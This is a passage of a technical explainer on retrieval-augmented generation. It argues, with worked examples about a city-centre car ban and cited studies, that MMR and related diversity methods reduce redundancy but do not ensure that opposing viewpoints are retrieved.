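# Why maximal marginal relevance and similar retrieval methods do not ensure a diversity of viewpoints

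## Background: how documents are chosen, and what diversity can mean

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents and a language model, the generator, uses them to answer a question. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAG has become the default way to give a model knowledge that its parameters do not hold, such as a client's files or yesterday's news. A RAG system usually passes only a few documents to the generator, so the rule that picks them strongly influences the answer.

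Many retrieval systems offer a diversity step in their rule for choosing documents. The best-known is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which picks documents one at a time, rewarding relevance to the question and penalising similarity to the documents already picked. Whether such a step brings in opposing views on a disputed question depends on what the system counts as similar and on what "diversity of viewpoints" means, which is not obvious.

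### From a question to an answer

Suppose someone asks a RAG system "Should city centres ban cars?", and the system can search a large collection of news articles, council reports and blog posts.

Before a question arrives, software cuts each document into passages, most simply by using overlapping windows of fixed length. A neural network called an encoder then turns each passage into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers or more, designed so that texts with related content have vectors that are close together. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) describes an influential early design that cut the English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages, most of them 100 words long, and gave each one a vector of 768 numbers.

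The question gets a vector too, and the system compares it with the vectors of the passages. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the toy vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. Karpukhin and colleagues used the numerator alone, which equals the cosine when every vector has length 1.

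The meaning of "close" depends on how the encoder was trained. Karpukhin and colleagues trained theirs on questions paired with passages that answer them, so that each question would be closer to its answer passage than to unrelated ones. A question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* can then match a passage about the "villain" Sauron, which a keyword search would struggle to find. The training questions were factual, and the training objective had no term for the opinion a passage expresses.

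The first search returns a candidate pool, perhaps 50 or 200 passages about cars in cities. The system then selects a few of these for the generator, which reads them with the question and writes an answer. The simplest selection rule is top-k retrieval, which picks the k passages (five, for instance) most similar to the question.

Some real systems also combine embeddings with keyword search, and some rescore the pool with a slower, more accurate model. In agentic RAG, the generator's output determines whether to search, for what, and how often. Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finding the Right Balance* that every such design still ends by selecting k documents from a finite pool, so the choice of whether to diversify comes up in all of them.

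### Why designers added a diversity step

If a news agency reports cleaner air after a car ban, and dozens of newspapers reprint the story with small changes, all the copies will be about equally close to the question. If one ranks high, so do the others, and five copies can fill all five places while giving the generator no more information than one would. *AdaGReS* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a common failure of top-k retrieval, especially when a corpus contains many near-copies or when software splits documents into densely overlapping passages. The duplicates use up the generator's limited input and can displace a passage it needed.

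Brouillette and colleagues describe a benchmark question that required two Wikipedia articles, "1925 Birthday Honours" and "George V". Top-k retrieval found the first, then filled the remaining four places with articles on the Birthday Honours of 1915, 1924, 1926 and 1927. A diversity rule that they designed recovered "George V" in fifth place. MMR removed the other Birthday Honours articles but still missed "George V", returning articles on Edward VII, George Champagne, Julius Meinl V and a Marquess of Bath instead. LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used toolkits for building RAG systems, nonetheless include MMR as an option that developers can turn on with a single setting.

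All such methods rest on two assumptions, which Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) spell out in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*: repetition wastes a fixed budget, and similarity of wording or meaning is a fair proxy for repetition. The first assumption comes from search engines for people, who dislike reading the same thing twice, and may not hold for language models. Ross and colleagues therefore tested it by asking models about invented events, which they could not answer from memory, and giving each model up to five documents that all supported the correct answer. Extra copies or paraphrases of one document made no significant difference, but documents from different genres, such as a news report and a blog post about the same event, raised correctness by 17% to 47%.

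This is good evidence that variety can help with factual answers. It has little bearing on a dispute over cars, because no two documents in the experiment gave conflicting answers.

### Questions of fact and questions of opinion

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) contrast two questions about tax. "What is the corporate tax rate in the United States?" has a definite answer, while "What do small business owners think about the current tax policy?" has as many answers as the owners have views.

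They express the difference in terms of uncertainty. Let θ stand for whatever the question asks about, and D for the documents. For a factual question, more documents should narrow the probabilities down to the one true value θ*:

$$P(\theta\mid D)\to\delta(\theta-\theta^*)$$

For a question of opinion, more documents should bring the probabilities closer to the actual spread of views in the population, and no further:

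$$P(\theta\mid D)\to P_{\mathrm{pop}}(\theta)$$

A system that keeps narrowing past that point reports a consensus that does not exist. The formula assumes that the documents are a fair sample of the population, but Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that a corpus may not be one.

Most tests of RAG concern factual questions. Of 36 evaluation datasets that Agrawal and colleagues surveyed, one addressed synthesizing opinions, and two others checked whether the retrieved documents included particular perspectives.

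A question with no single correct answer may still have several reasonable ones. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people would agree with it. It calls an answer reasonable if the evidence is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree. "Should city centres ban cars?" has several reasonable answers, but it also raises factual questions, such as how far pollution fell in a city that tried a ban. Searching for opposing views on those factual questions could do harm by giving a wrong figure the same standing as a right one.

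### Topic, argument and stance

A passage's topic is what it is about. Its argument is the consideration it puts forward. Its stance is whether it supports, opposes or is neutral on a given proposition, here that city centres should ban cars. Four invented passages on the same topic show how these come apart:

| Passage | Subject of the argument | Stance |
|---|---|---|
| A. "The air on the high street is cleaner since the ban." | Air quality | For |
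| B. "Children can cross the square safely now." | Road safety | For |
| C. "The ban just moved the exhaust fumes to the ring road." | Air quality | Against |
| D. "Customers who used to drive here now shop elsewhere." | Trade | Against |

A and B agree about the ban for different reasons, while A and C discuss the same reason but disagree. Someone who wants a varied selection has to decide which of these differences counts.

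In *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics* (Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju, 2020), a viewpoint may be a stance or the reasons underlying one. Draws and colleagues use the question of whether zoos should exist, and grade stance on seven points, from closing every zoo as soon as possible to opening more. Some viewpoints do not fit on a scale of for and against. *Learning Marginal Viewpoint Utility for Budgeted Evidence Selection in RAG* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an account of electoral participation, which should include people who voted, people who did not, and people who were ineligible.

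Semantic diversity is dissimilarity of content, usually measured as distance between embeddings. In news recommendation, *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces* (2021) found that existing methods defined diversity as dissimilarity and in practice varied the topic, for example by placing a story on the coronavirus beside one on a farmers' strike. For the car question, a selection with one passage each on parking fees, trams and café terraces could be semantically diverse even if every passage came from a supporter of the ban.

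The mismatch can run in both directions. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Factual Yet One-Sided* that documents on the same side may use different arguments and wording, and so lie far apart. Agrawal and colleagues argue that opposing documents on one topic may share so much vocabulary that they lie close together. MMR would then penalise choosing both, as might happen with A and C in the table. How often this happens depends on the embedding and has to be measured.

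### Coverage, balance and proportion

Even when every stance and argument is correctly labelled, "a diverse selection" could mean at least three things. Perspective coverage means that every known viewpoint appears at least once. Stance balance means equal numbers of supporting and opposing documents. Proportional representation means that opinions appear in the same proportions as in a chosen population or corpus.

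In an invented example, ten documents discuss the car ban. Eight favour it, five because of air quality, two because of road safety and one because of noise. Two oppose it, one because of trade and one because of access for disabled people. The generator has room for five documents.

| Aim | Selection | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective coverage, counting each argument as a viewpoint | One document per argument | 3 | 2 |
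| Stance balance | Two from each side, one place empty | 2 | 2 |
| Proportional representation of the ten | Four fifths in favour | 4 | 1 |

Each of these selections meets only one of the three aims. The proportional one leaves out an argument against the ban. The balanced one has to leave out an argument for the ban, and it cannot exceed four documents because the pool contains only two documents against it. Top-k retrieval might return the five documents on air quality and meet none of the aims. If only the two stances counted as viewpoints, all three selections in the table would achieve full coverage, so a claim about coverage means little unless it specifies which viewpoints were counted.

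The score also depends on the measure. Duan and colleagues use the fraction of viewpoints present, so the proportional selection, which includes at most four of the five arguments, scores at most 0.8. Chen and Choi (2024), in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, use an all-or-nothing measure, on which the same selection scores 0.

For balance and proportion, Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, offer a single formula with an adjustable target:

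$$\sum_{o} p(o)\,\log\frac{p(o)}{q(o)}$$

p(o) is the share that opinion o should have, and q(o) is the share it has in the selection. A score of 0 means the shares match exactly. If the target is the 80–20 split of the ten documents, the four-to-one selection scores 0 and the two-to-two selection about 0.19 (with natural logarithms). If the target is an even split, the two-to-two selection scores 0 and the four-to-one selection about 0.22. The formula does not determine which target is right. Vrijenhoek and colleagues derive the targets from theories of democracy. Under a participatory theory, the selection should reflect the opinions prevalent in society. Under a deliberative theory, it should give opinions equal space, and under a critical theory, it should give extra weight to those that society underrepresents.

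Coverage and balance can both produce false balance, in which a marginal or poorly supported position appears equal to a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues raise this risk for coverage and suggest stating how much support each answer has. Coverage also depends on who drew up the list of viewpoints. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a benchmark can measure coverage only relative to the viewpoints that its data collection made observable.

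Proportional representation avoids giving two documents the same weight as eight, but it requires deciding whose opinions the proportions should reflect. The eight-to-two split might reflect the opinions of residents, or only those of people who write articles about cities. Proportional representation can also leave minority views out of a small selection, since a view with a 5% share would be due only a quarter of a place among five documents.

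Experiments also show this difference. *WARP* (Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared answers written from documents selected in two ways. One method matched the shares of opinion in a collection of reviews, and the other spread the documents across the range of opinion. The matching method led by 8 percentage points when language models judged whether the answers reflected how common each view was, but the two methods did about equally well when the models judged only whether the answers mentioned every perspective.

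### Opinions retrieved and opinions reported

A diversity step could change the mix of opinions in the retrieved documents and in the generated answer, and each effect needs its own test. To test retrieval, we can compare the mix of opinions in the diversified selection with the mix in the top-k selection from the same candidate pool. For the car question, that means counting supporters and opponents in both. To test the answer, we can compare the mix of opinions the generator reports when it receives each selection.

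A change in the retrieved documents need not change the generated answer. Suppose diversification turns five documents in favour of the ban into four in favour and one against. The generator may present the objection fairly, mention it in half a sentence, or write up the majority view as though everyone shared it. Even with the original five documents, it might have raised the objection from what it learned in training. Ross and colleagues add that a model may treat repetition as a sign of strength, so the four agreeing documents could influence the answer more than their arguments justify.

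Standard checks on answers can miss all of this. Many test whether an answer is faithful to the retrieved documents, and as Yang and colleagues observe, an answer that faithfully restates a one-sided selection can score well. They instead measured each answer's stance directly. A separate language model labelled each answer as supporting (+1), neutral (0) or opposing (−1), and they averaged the labels over a set of controversial questions. They left out refusals, because counting a refusal as 0 would make a system that declines to answer look more neutral. An average near 0 could come from even-handed answers or from one-sided answers that cancel out.

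## What maximal marginal relevance and related methods reward

MMR is more than twenty years older than RAG. *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries* (Carbonell and Goldstein, 1998) proposed it to reduce repetition in search results and automatic summaries. The paper found the clearest benefit in summaries of several documents, such as news stories about one event.

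Carbonell and Goldstein asked five undergraduates to search for information with MMR and with a standard relevance ranking, without explaining how either one ordered its results. Most preferred MMR because they felt it gave the broadest and most interesting topics, and four of the five chose it for a final search task. They preferred the standard ranking for a closer look at related documents. Carbonell and Goldstein did not count the opinions in the results, and nothing in the paper suggests that they meant MMR to vary those opinions.

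### The rule, step by step

At each step MMR chooses the document

$$d^*=\arg\max_{d\in R\setminus S}\Big[\lambda\,\mathrm{Sim}_1(d,q)-(1-\lambda)\max_{d'\in S}\mathrm{Sim}_2(d,d')\Big]$$

Here q is the question, R is the candidate pool, and S is the set of documents already chosen. Sim₁ measures how relevant a document is to the question, and Sim₂ measures how much two documents resemble each other. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of relevance against the weight of the penalty. The selection goes as follows:

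1. The first search returns the pool R. MMR can only choose from this pool, so an opinion that the first search missed is out of reach.
2. S starts empty and there is nothing to resemble, so the penalty is 0 and the most relevant document gets the first place.
3. For each remaining document, the software finds the chosen document that it resembles most, and subtracts that similarity (times 1 − λ) from its relevance (times λ).
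4. The document with the highest score joins S. The software then updates the penalties and repeats step 3 until it has k documents.

This is a greedy procedure, meaning that it takes the best next document and never revisits an earlier choice. Greedy selection takes far less computation than comparing every possible set, since there are about 75 million ways to choose five documents from a pool of 100. It also gives the first document a lot of influence, because every later candidate has to differ from it.

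MMR has no penalty when λ = 1, which makes it the same as top-k retrieval, and when λ = 0 it chooses every document after the first only by its dissimilarity to those already chosen. Carbonell and Goldstein suggested that searchers start with λ at about 0.3 to survey a subject, then reword the query and raise λ to about 0.7 to focus on the part that matters to them. A RAG system normally uses a fixed λ, with no searcher to adjust it.

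The formula has no term for stance, which can affect the choice only by changing one of the two similarities. Both are usually cosine similarities between embeddings. Duan and colleagues make the same point by writing the MMR score as a sum of two terms with fixed weights, relevance and similarity to the selection. Neither term records which viewpoints the selection already contains. An engineer could instead define Sim₂ as closeness of opinion, but would then need a way to measure opinions.

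### An example in which MMR removes the only opponent

Consider four invented passages on the car ban, lettered afresh:

| Passage | Stance | Subject of the argument | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | For | Air quality | 0.90 |
| B | Against | Air quality | 0.88 |
| C | For | Road safety | 0.80 |
| D | For | Trade | 0.78 |

Passage A says the air has been cleaner since the ban, but passage B says the fumes have only moved elsewhere. The two share most of their vocabulary, so their similarity is 0.85. C has a similarity of 0.45 to both A and B, and D has a similarity of 0.40 to A, B and C. The system can select three passages, and λ is 0.5.

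A has the highest relevance and goes in first. The scores for the second place are then:

| Candidate | Half its relevance | Half its similarity to A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.440 | 0.425 | 0.015 |
| C | 0.400 | 0.225 | 0.175 |
| D | 0.390 | 0.200 | 0.190 |

MMR therefore selects D second. A is still the closest selected passage to both B and C, so their scores stay at 0.015 and 0.175, and MMR selects C third. All three selected passages favour the ban. Top-k retrieval would have selected A, B and C, and B opposes the ban.

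The result holds for a wide range of λ. B is selected only when λ exceeds 9/11, or about 0.82, and the penalty has little effect at such values. The example assumes that relevance comes from a separate scoring model, which the definition of MMR allows. If all the figures were cosines from one set of embeddings, the similarity of A and D would have to be at least 0.43.

Duan and colleagues report a real case of the same kind, using a question about electoral participation that has three possible answers. MMR chose 12 survey responses, all supporting the same answer. A selector they had trained on labelled viewpoints covered all three answers in its first three picks. This was only one question, chosen to show a contrast. On average in their tests, MMR covered more viewpoints than plain relevance ranking.

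### An example in which MMR brings the opponent in

Now suppose the pool contains three near-copies of one article in favour of the ban, with relevance 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88 and a similarity of 0.95 to one another. The fourth passage opposes the ban and has a relevance of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.50 to each copy.

Top-k retrieval selects the three copies. MMR, again with λ = 0.5, selects the first copy first. The second copy then scores 0.445 − 0.475 = −0.030, the third scores −0.035, and the opponent scores 0.400 − 0.250 = 0.150, so MMR selects the opponent second. (Negative scores are not a problem, because only the order matters.) MMR selects the second copy last, which gives two supporters and an opponent instead of three supporters.

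In both examples, MMR passed over the passage that most resembled those already chosen. This was the opposing passage in the first example and a copy of a supporting passage in the second. If the fourth passage in the second example had favoured the ban, with the same relevance and similarities, MMR would still have chosen it. MMR can therefore be expected to help when the majority side contains near-copies, as long as the pool also contains an opposing passage with different content.

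### A toy model of when a rebuttal counts as a repetition

The similarity values above were chosen arbitrarily. A small model can illustrate what such values depend on, although real embeddings do not divide so neatly.

Suppose that each passage's embedding is a sum of three parts, for topic, argument and stance:

$$\mathbf{v}=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mathbf{t}+\sqrt{\beta}\,\mathbf{a}+\sqrt{\gamma}\,\mathbf{s},\qquad \alpha+\beta+\gamma=1$$

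The vectors **t**, **a** and **s** have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so the squared weights α, β and γ are the shares of the embedding that belong to topic, argument and stance. All the passages are about the car ban, so they have the same **t**. Passages on the same argument have the same **a**, and the **a** vectors of passages on different arguments are at right angles. Supporters' passages have **s** and opponents' passages have −**s**.

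The cosine similarity of two passages is then α, plus β if they discuss the same argument, plus γ if they agree or minus γ if they disagree. For a passage compared with one that MMR has already chosen, this gives:

| The new passage | Similarity | Weak stance weight | Strong stance weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the argument for the same side | α + β + γ = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rebuts the same argument | α + β − γ | 0.85 | 0.40 |
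| Brings a new argument for the same side | α + γ | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Brings a new argument for the other side | α − γ | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The third column uses α = 0.375, β = 0.55 and γ = 0.075, which reproduce A's similarity to B and to C in the first example, but not the other similarities there. The fourth uses α = 0.5, β = 0.2 and γ = 0.3.

MMR penalises the rebuttal more than the new argument for the same side when

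$$\alpha+\beta-\gamma>\alpha+\gamma,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad \beta>2\gamma$$

The factor of 2 arises because changing sides moves the stance part from +γ to −γ, while changing the argument only removes β. The topic weight cancels out. If embeddings depend mainly on what a passage discusses and only slightly on which side it takes, MMR will select another supporting passage with a new reason over an opposing passage that answers the first reason. Agrawal and colleagues warn about this situation.

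The bottom row of the table, however, shows that an opposing passage with a new argument has the lowest similarity whenever γ is above 0. If such a passage is in the pool and is about as relevant as the rest, MMR will choose it second. The model therefore does not support a blanket claim that MMR suppresses opposition. In the first example, the problem was that the only opposing passage in the pool was a rebuttal.

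Under this model, MMR stops favoring an opponent with a new argument once the selection contains one passage from each side. Any further passage with a new argument then has a similarity of α + γ to a chosen passage on its own side. Because MMR uses only the largest similarity, supporters and opponents with new arguments receive the same penalty, and MMR ranks them by relevance. In a pool where nine passages in ten support the ban, most of the remaining places would go to supporters unless the opponents were more relevant.

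Duan and colleagues describe AdaGReS, the method of Peng and colleagues, as adding up a candidate's similarities to all the chosen passages instead of taking the largest. In the toy model, if the selection contains n passages, of which n₊ are for and n₋ are against, a new argument in favour has a total similarity of nα + γ(n₊ − n₋), and a new argument against has nα − γ(n₊ − n₋). The side with more passages therefore faces the larger penalty at every step, which pushes the selection towards stance balance, though only slightly if γ is tiny.

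The wording of the question also affects which passages MMR selects. "Should city centres ban cars?" might have an embedding with no stance component, but the embedding of "Why should city centres ban cars?" probably leans towards the supporters. Suppose the question has a squared weight of δ in the supporting direction and 1 − δ on the topic. A supporter's relevance is then 2√(δγ) higher than an opponent's. Once one supporter has been selected, the penalty for an opponent with a new argument is 2γ lower than for another supporter with a new argument. At λ = 0.5 the opponent scores higher only if γ is greater than δ, so a question that leans more strongly than the passages do can cancel the advantage MMR gives the other side.

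All of this turns on the relative sizes of β and γ in real embeddings, which no argument from the formula can settle.

### Other measures of spread

MMR compares a candidate with its nearest neighbour in the selection. Several other methods score a selection as a whole, which is more principled, but they usually start from the same table of similarities between embeddings, so they may not do better at selecting different opinions.

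A determinantal point process (DPP) assigns a probability to every possible selection and gives higher probabilities to selections whose members differ. Physicists first used DPPs to describe fermions, particles that avoid being in the same state. Kulesza and Taskar (2012), in *Learning Determinantal Point Processes*, applied them to summaries of news stories. In their version the probability of a selection Y is proportional to

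$$\Big(\prod_{i\in Y} r_i^2\Big)\det(K_Y)$$

where rᵢ is the quality of document i (here, its relevance) and K_Y is the table of similarities among the selected documents, with 1s on the diagonal. The determinant of a table is a single number that can be read as a squared volume. If each document is an arrow of length 1, the determinant is the squared volume of the box that the arrows span, and the box flattens as the arrows come together. For two documents with similarity s it equals 1 − s². A and B from the first example score 0.28 and A and D score 0.84, so a DPP prefers the pair that agrees.

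Kulesza and Taskar point out that a DPP can make two items less likely to appear together than they would be by chance, but never more likely. Someone who wants each claim to come with its rebuttal needs the two to be more likely to appear together than by chance. Better embeddings could stop a DPP from separating the two passages, but the DPP still cannot reward putting them together.

One RAG method uses the DPP specifically to avoid disagreement. *SMART-RAG* (Li, Hu and Wan, 2024) gives the example of one passage claiming that a treatment cut symptoms by 50% and another claiming that it does nothing, and argues that such a pair can confuse the generator. The method uses a language model trained to recognise contradiction to estimate how likely each pair of passages is to conflict, then reduces the similarity of pairs that do not. At one setting, a pair certain not to conflict keeps 45%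 of its similarity, while a pair certain to conflict keeps all of it. Contradiction therefore makes the DPP less likely to select both passages, much as repetition does. On a fact-checking test, this raised accuracy from 92.3% to 93.5%. The design is defensible there because all the test questions had definite answers, but on the car question it would work against selecting A and B together.

Submodular functions are a broader family. *DRAG* (Cortes-Lemos, 2025), a thesis on using them in RAG, defines them by diminishing returns, meaning that adding a document to a small selection is worth at least as much as adding it to a larger selection that contains the small one.

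$$f(X\cup\{v\})-f(X)\;\ge\; f(Y\cup\{v\})-f(Y)$$

A common example is facility location, named after the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. For each document in the pool, it finds the most similar document in the selection, then adds up those similarities. A selection scores well when everything in the pool has a close representative. In the first example, A and B have a similarity of 0.85, so choosing A counts as representing B well, even though B rejects A's claim.

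In *Dartboard*, Pickett, Hartman and colleagues (2024) derive a similar score in a different way for a RAG method of the same name. They suppose that one passage in the collection is the right one, that the question indicates roughly where it lies, and that the system has k guesses, the best of which should land as close as possible to the right passage. If asked for facts about sharks, a system gains little by guessing "Sharks are boneless", "Sharks have no bones" and "Sharks do not have any bones", so the method favors varied passages without a separate penalty for repetition. The resulting formula is essentially facility location with more weight on the more relevant passages. The assumption of a single right passage suits a question of fact much better than a dispute.

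The Vendi score reports spread as an effective number of distinct documents. Divide the similarity table of n documents by n, find its eigenvalues μ₁ to μₙ (which add up to 1), and compute

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \mu_i\log\mu_i\Big)$$

A set of identical documents scores 1, and a set of n documents whose vectors are all at right angles to each other scores n. A and B together count as 1.3 documents, and A and D together count as 1.8.

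Applied to every possible selection of three from the first example, the measures give:

| Selection | Opponents | Determinant | DPP score with relevance | Facility location | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (top-k) | 1 | 0.22 | 0.087 | 3.40 | 2.04 |
| A, B, D | 1 | 0.23 | 0.088 | 3.45 | 2.08 |
| A, C, D (MMR) | 0 | 0.62 | 0.196 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| B, C, D | 1 | 0.62 | 0.187 | 3.85 | 2.55 |

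Moving from top-k retrieval to MMR improves every score in the table but removes the only opponent. In the last two rows, one selection is unanimous and the other is divided, but they score the same on all three measures of spread because B is as far from C and D as A is. The DPP ranks the unanimous selection higher only because A is slightly more relevant than B.

Brouillette and colleagues note that the Vendi score counts geometrically distinct embeddings, not pieces of evidence with distinct meanings. They use it to decide when to diversify. If the Vendi score of the top-k selection is lower than the number of separate pieces of evidence that the question needs, the system switches to a diversity method. Otherwise it keeps the top-k selection. Suppose this rule were applied to the two invented examples, with two pieces of evidence required, one for each side. The top-k selection in the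 first example scores 2.04, so the system would leave it alone and keep B. The three near-copies in the second score 1.18, so the system would diversify and include the opposing passage. Both outcomes are the desired ones, but the first score is barely above the threshold of 2, and the rule would make the same decisions if every passage favoured the ban. The score detects redundancy, which in these examples happens to occur in the case where MMR is useful.

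### Methods that cover a list of aspects

Some long-established search methods do not rely on dissimilarity. In *Diversity & Novelty*, a set of lecture slides on information retrieval, Setty and Strötgen call MMR an implicit method because it works directly on the contents of documents. Explicit methods start from a list of aspects of the query and track which ones the selected documents cover. The standard example is the query "jaguar", for which some people want the car and others the cat.

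IA-Select, an early explicit method, looks for the selection S that maximises

$$\sum_{c}P(c\mid q)\Big(1-\prod_{d\in S}\big(1-P(d\mid q,c)\big)\Big)$$

P(c|q) is the probability that someone who types query q wants aspect c, and P(d|q,c) is the probability that document d would satisfy that person. The product is the probability that every document in the selection fails to satisfy them, so the sum is the probability that an average user finds at least one satisfactory document. Finding the best selection is computationally hard. But because the sum is submodular, choosing documents greedily achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value, a classical result that Setty and Strötgen cite.

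The aspects can be viewpoints. In the car question, the two aspects could be "for" and "against", each with a probability of 0.5, and the relevance figures from the first example could serve as the chances that a passage satisfies a user looking for its side. A ranks first, with a gain of 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45. The chance that a user wants supporting material and has not found it then drops to 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, so C has a gain of only 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. B ranks second, with a gain of 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44. B's similarity to A has no effect because the formula does not include it.

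The same method gives the opposite result with a different list, because an explicit method diversifies across the aspects in its list. If the aspects are air quality, road safety and trade, each equally likely, choosing A nearly satisfies the air-quality aspect, so B adds little. The method then selects A, C and D, the same three supporters that MMR chose.

IA-Select also stops caring about an aspect after one very good document. That is reasonable for someone who wants the jaguar's top speed, and less so for someone who wants to understand the case against a policy. When every aspect has such a document, Setty and Strötgen observe, the remaining choices become arbitrary. xQuAD, a later method, reduces this problem by mixing in ordinary relevance:

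$$(1-\lambda)\,P(d\mid q)+\lambda\sum_i P(q_i\mid q)\,P(d\mid q_i)\prod_{d'\in S}\big(1-P(d'\mid q_i)\big)$$

Here each qᵢ is a narrower query that represents one aspect, and λ is the weight on diversity, whereas in MMR it is the weight on relevance. Once good documents have covered all the aspects, the second term is close to 0 and xQuAD ranks by relevance alone.

PM-2 aims at proportions instead of coverage. It borrows a method for giving seats in a parliament to parties, in which the next seat goes to the party with the largest value of

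$$\frac{v_i}{2s_i+1}$$

where vᵢ is the party's share of the vote and sᵢ is the number of seats it already has. Treat the two stances as parties with 80% and 20% of the vote, and a selection of five documents as the parliament. Supporters get the first seat (80 against 20) and the second (26.7 against 20). The third goes to the opponents, since 20 now beats 80/5 = 16, and supporters get the last two. The result is four to one, the proportional selection for the ten documents on the car ban described earlier. With equal shares for the two sides, the same procedure would aim at stance balance. PM-2 also allows a document to belong partly to several aspects and divides its seat among them, which would suit an article that concedes a point to the other side.

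These methods can therefore express perspective coverage, stance balance and proportional representation, which MMR cannot. Unlike MMR, however, they must be given a list of viewpoints, a weight for each, and an estimate of which viewpoints each document supports. In their original form, the methods took aspects from existing sources about subject matter. IA-Select used categories from a topic taxonomy, and xQuAD used a web search engine's query suggestions. Suggestions for "city centre car ban" might well be about dates, exemptions and fines.

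Optimising for viewpoints is feasible once the passages are labelled. Duan and colleagues prove that the number of distinct viewpoints in a selection is also a submodular function, so greedy selection has the same 63% guarantee if all the passages are equally long. The guarantee no longer holds if their lengths vary and the limit is on total length, because greedy selection can pick one long passage that covers two viewpoints and leave no room for many short passages that would each have covered a different one.

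Without viewpoint labels, an explicit method relies on similarity between texts, as MMR does. Duan and colleagues tested xQuAD this way, grouping the passages in each pool by the closeness of their embeddings and treating each group as an aspect. With a limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) of text, this version covered a smaller share of the annotated viewpoints than MMR did on three of four benchmarks. On the fourth, both covered all the viewpoints.

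## Whether text embeddings register which side a passage takes

Text embeddings carry some information about stance, but it usually has only a small effect on cosine similarity, which MMR normally uses to calculate its penalty. A passage and its rebuttal can therefore be closer together than two passages that make the same point in different words. Distance reflects stance better when opposing sides use different vocabularies.

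### Why training rewards a shared subject

Retrieval encoders like that of Karpukhin and colleagues learn to place a question q closer to a passage p⁺ that answers it than to a set N of passages that answer other questions, typically by minimising

$$-\log\frac{e^{q\cdot p^+}}{e^{q\cdot p^+}+\sum_{p\in N}e^{q\cdot p}}$$

If nearly everything in N is about other subjects, an encoder can achieve a low value by representing subject matter alone.

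Suppose the training data pair the question "Should city centres ban cars?" with a passage for the ban in one example and a passage against it in another. Training pulls both passages' embeddings towards the question's, and so towards each other. If each passage reaches a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the question, their similarity to each other must be at least 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62. The training objective does not require the remaining distance between them to reflect their disagreement.

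Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) argue in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* that most of the tasks used to train and evaluate general-purpose encoders reward placing texts on the same topic close together, whether or not one person could endorse both. One partial exception is the supervised version of SimCSE, a 2021 encoder, which was trained to push apart pairs of sentences that people had labelled as contradictory and to pull together pairs in which one sentence entailed the other.

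### Opposed and agreeing texts compared

Blair and colleagues give the example of the statement "It should be legal. Religion has no place in politics" and two variants. One reverses the opinion but keeps most of the words, changing "legal" to "illegal" and saying that religion does have a place in politics. The other keeps the opinion but changes the words, arguing that freedom requires secular legislation. With Sentence-T5-XL, an encoder published in 2022, the original has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the opposed variant and 0.82 with the agreeing one.

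If MMR had already chosen the original, it would penalise the opposed variant more than the other one. The difference is small, though, and at λ = 0.5 MMR would still choose the opposed variant if its relevance were more than 0.05 higher. If wording replaces argument in the toy model, the two cosines imply a weight of 0.18 for wording and 0.065 for stance, which satisfies β > 2γ.

To test this more widely, Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 875 statements from participants in online deliberations in the same two ways. The agreeing variant was closer to the original in 48.3% of cases with Sentence-T5-XL, 26.7% with e5-large-v2, 8.2% with all-mpnet-base-v2 and 6.3% with BGE-large. Random guessing would give 50%. If MMR with BGE-large had already selected the original and both variants were equally relevant, it would choose the agreeing variant over the opposing one about 94 times in 100.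 These cases are deliberately hard, so they show whether cosine similarity tracks wording or opinion when the two conflict, but not how often they conflict in a real candidate pool.

The result is less extreme for arguments that people wrote themselves. *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza* (Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil, 2024) used debates from Kialo, a website where users attach arguments for and against to a claim. *NLP-Driven Approaches to Measuring Online Polarization and Radicalization* (Ghafouri, 2024), a thesis that includes this study, reports that all-mpnet-base-v2 gave agreeing and opposing pairs almost the same distribution of cosine similarities. The two distributions differed by 0.004 on the measure that Vrijenhoek and colleagues apply to shares of opinion, where 0 means a perfect match. NV-Embed-v1, a much larger encoder that led a public leaderboard at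 the time, also separated the pairs poorly.

If a candidate pool resembles Kialo, MMR's penalty should fall about equally on supporting and opposing passages, so the mix of opinions would depend on relevance and on what the pool contained. Plain contradictions are easier to detect. With the same encoder, the difference between entailing and contradictory pairs was 3.5 on short sentence pairs from a 2014 test set.

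### When distance follows opinion

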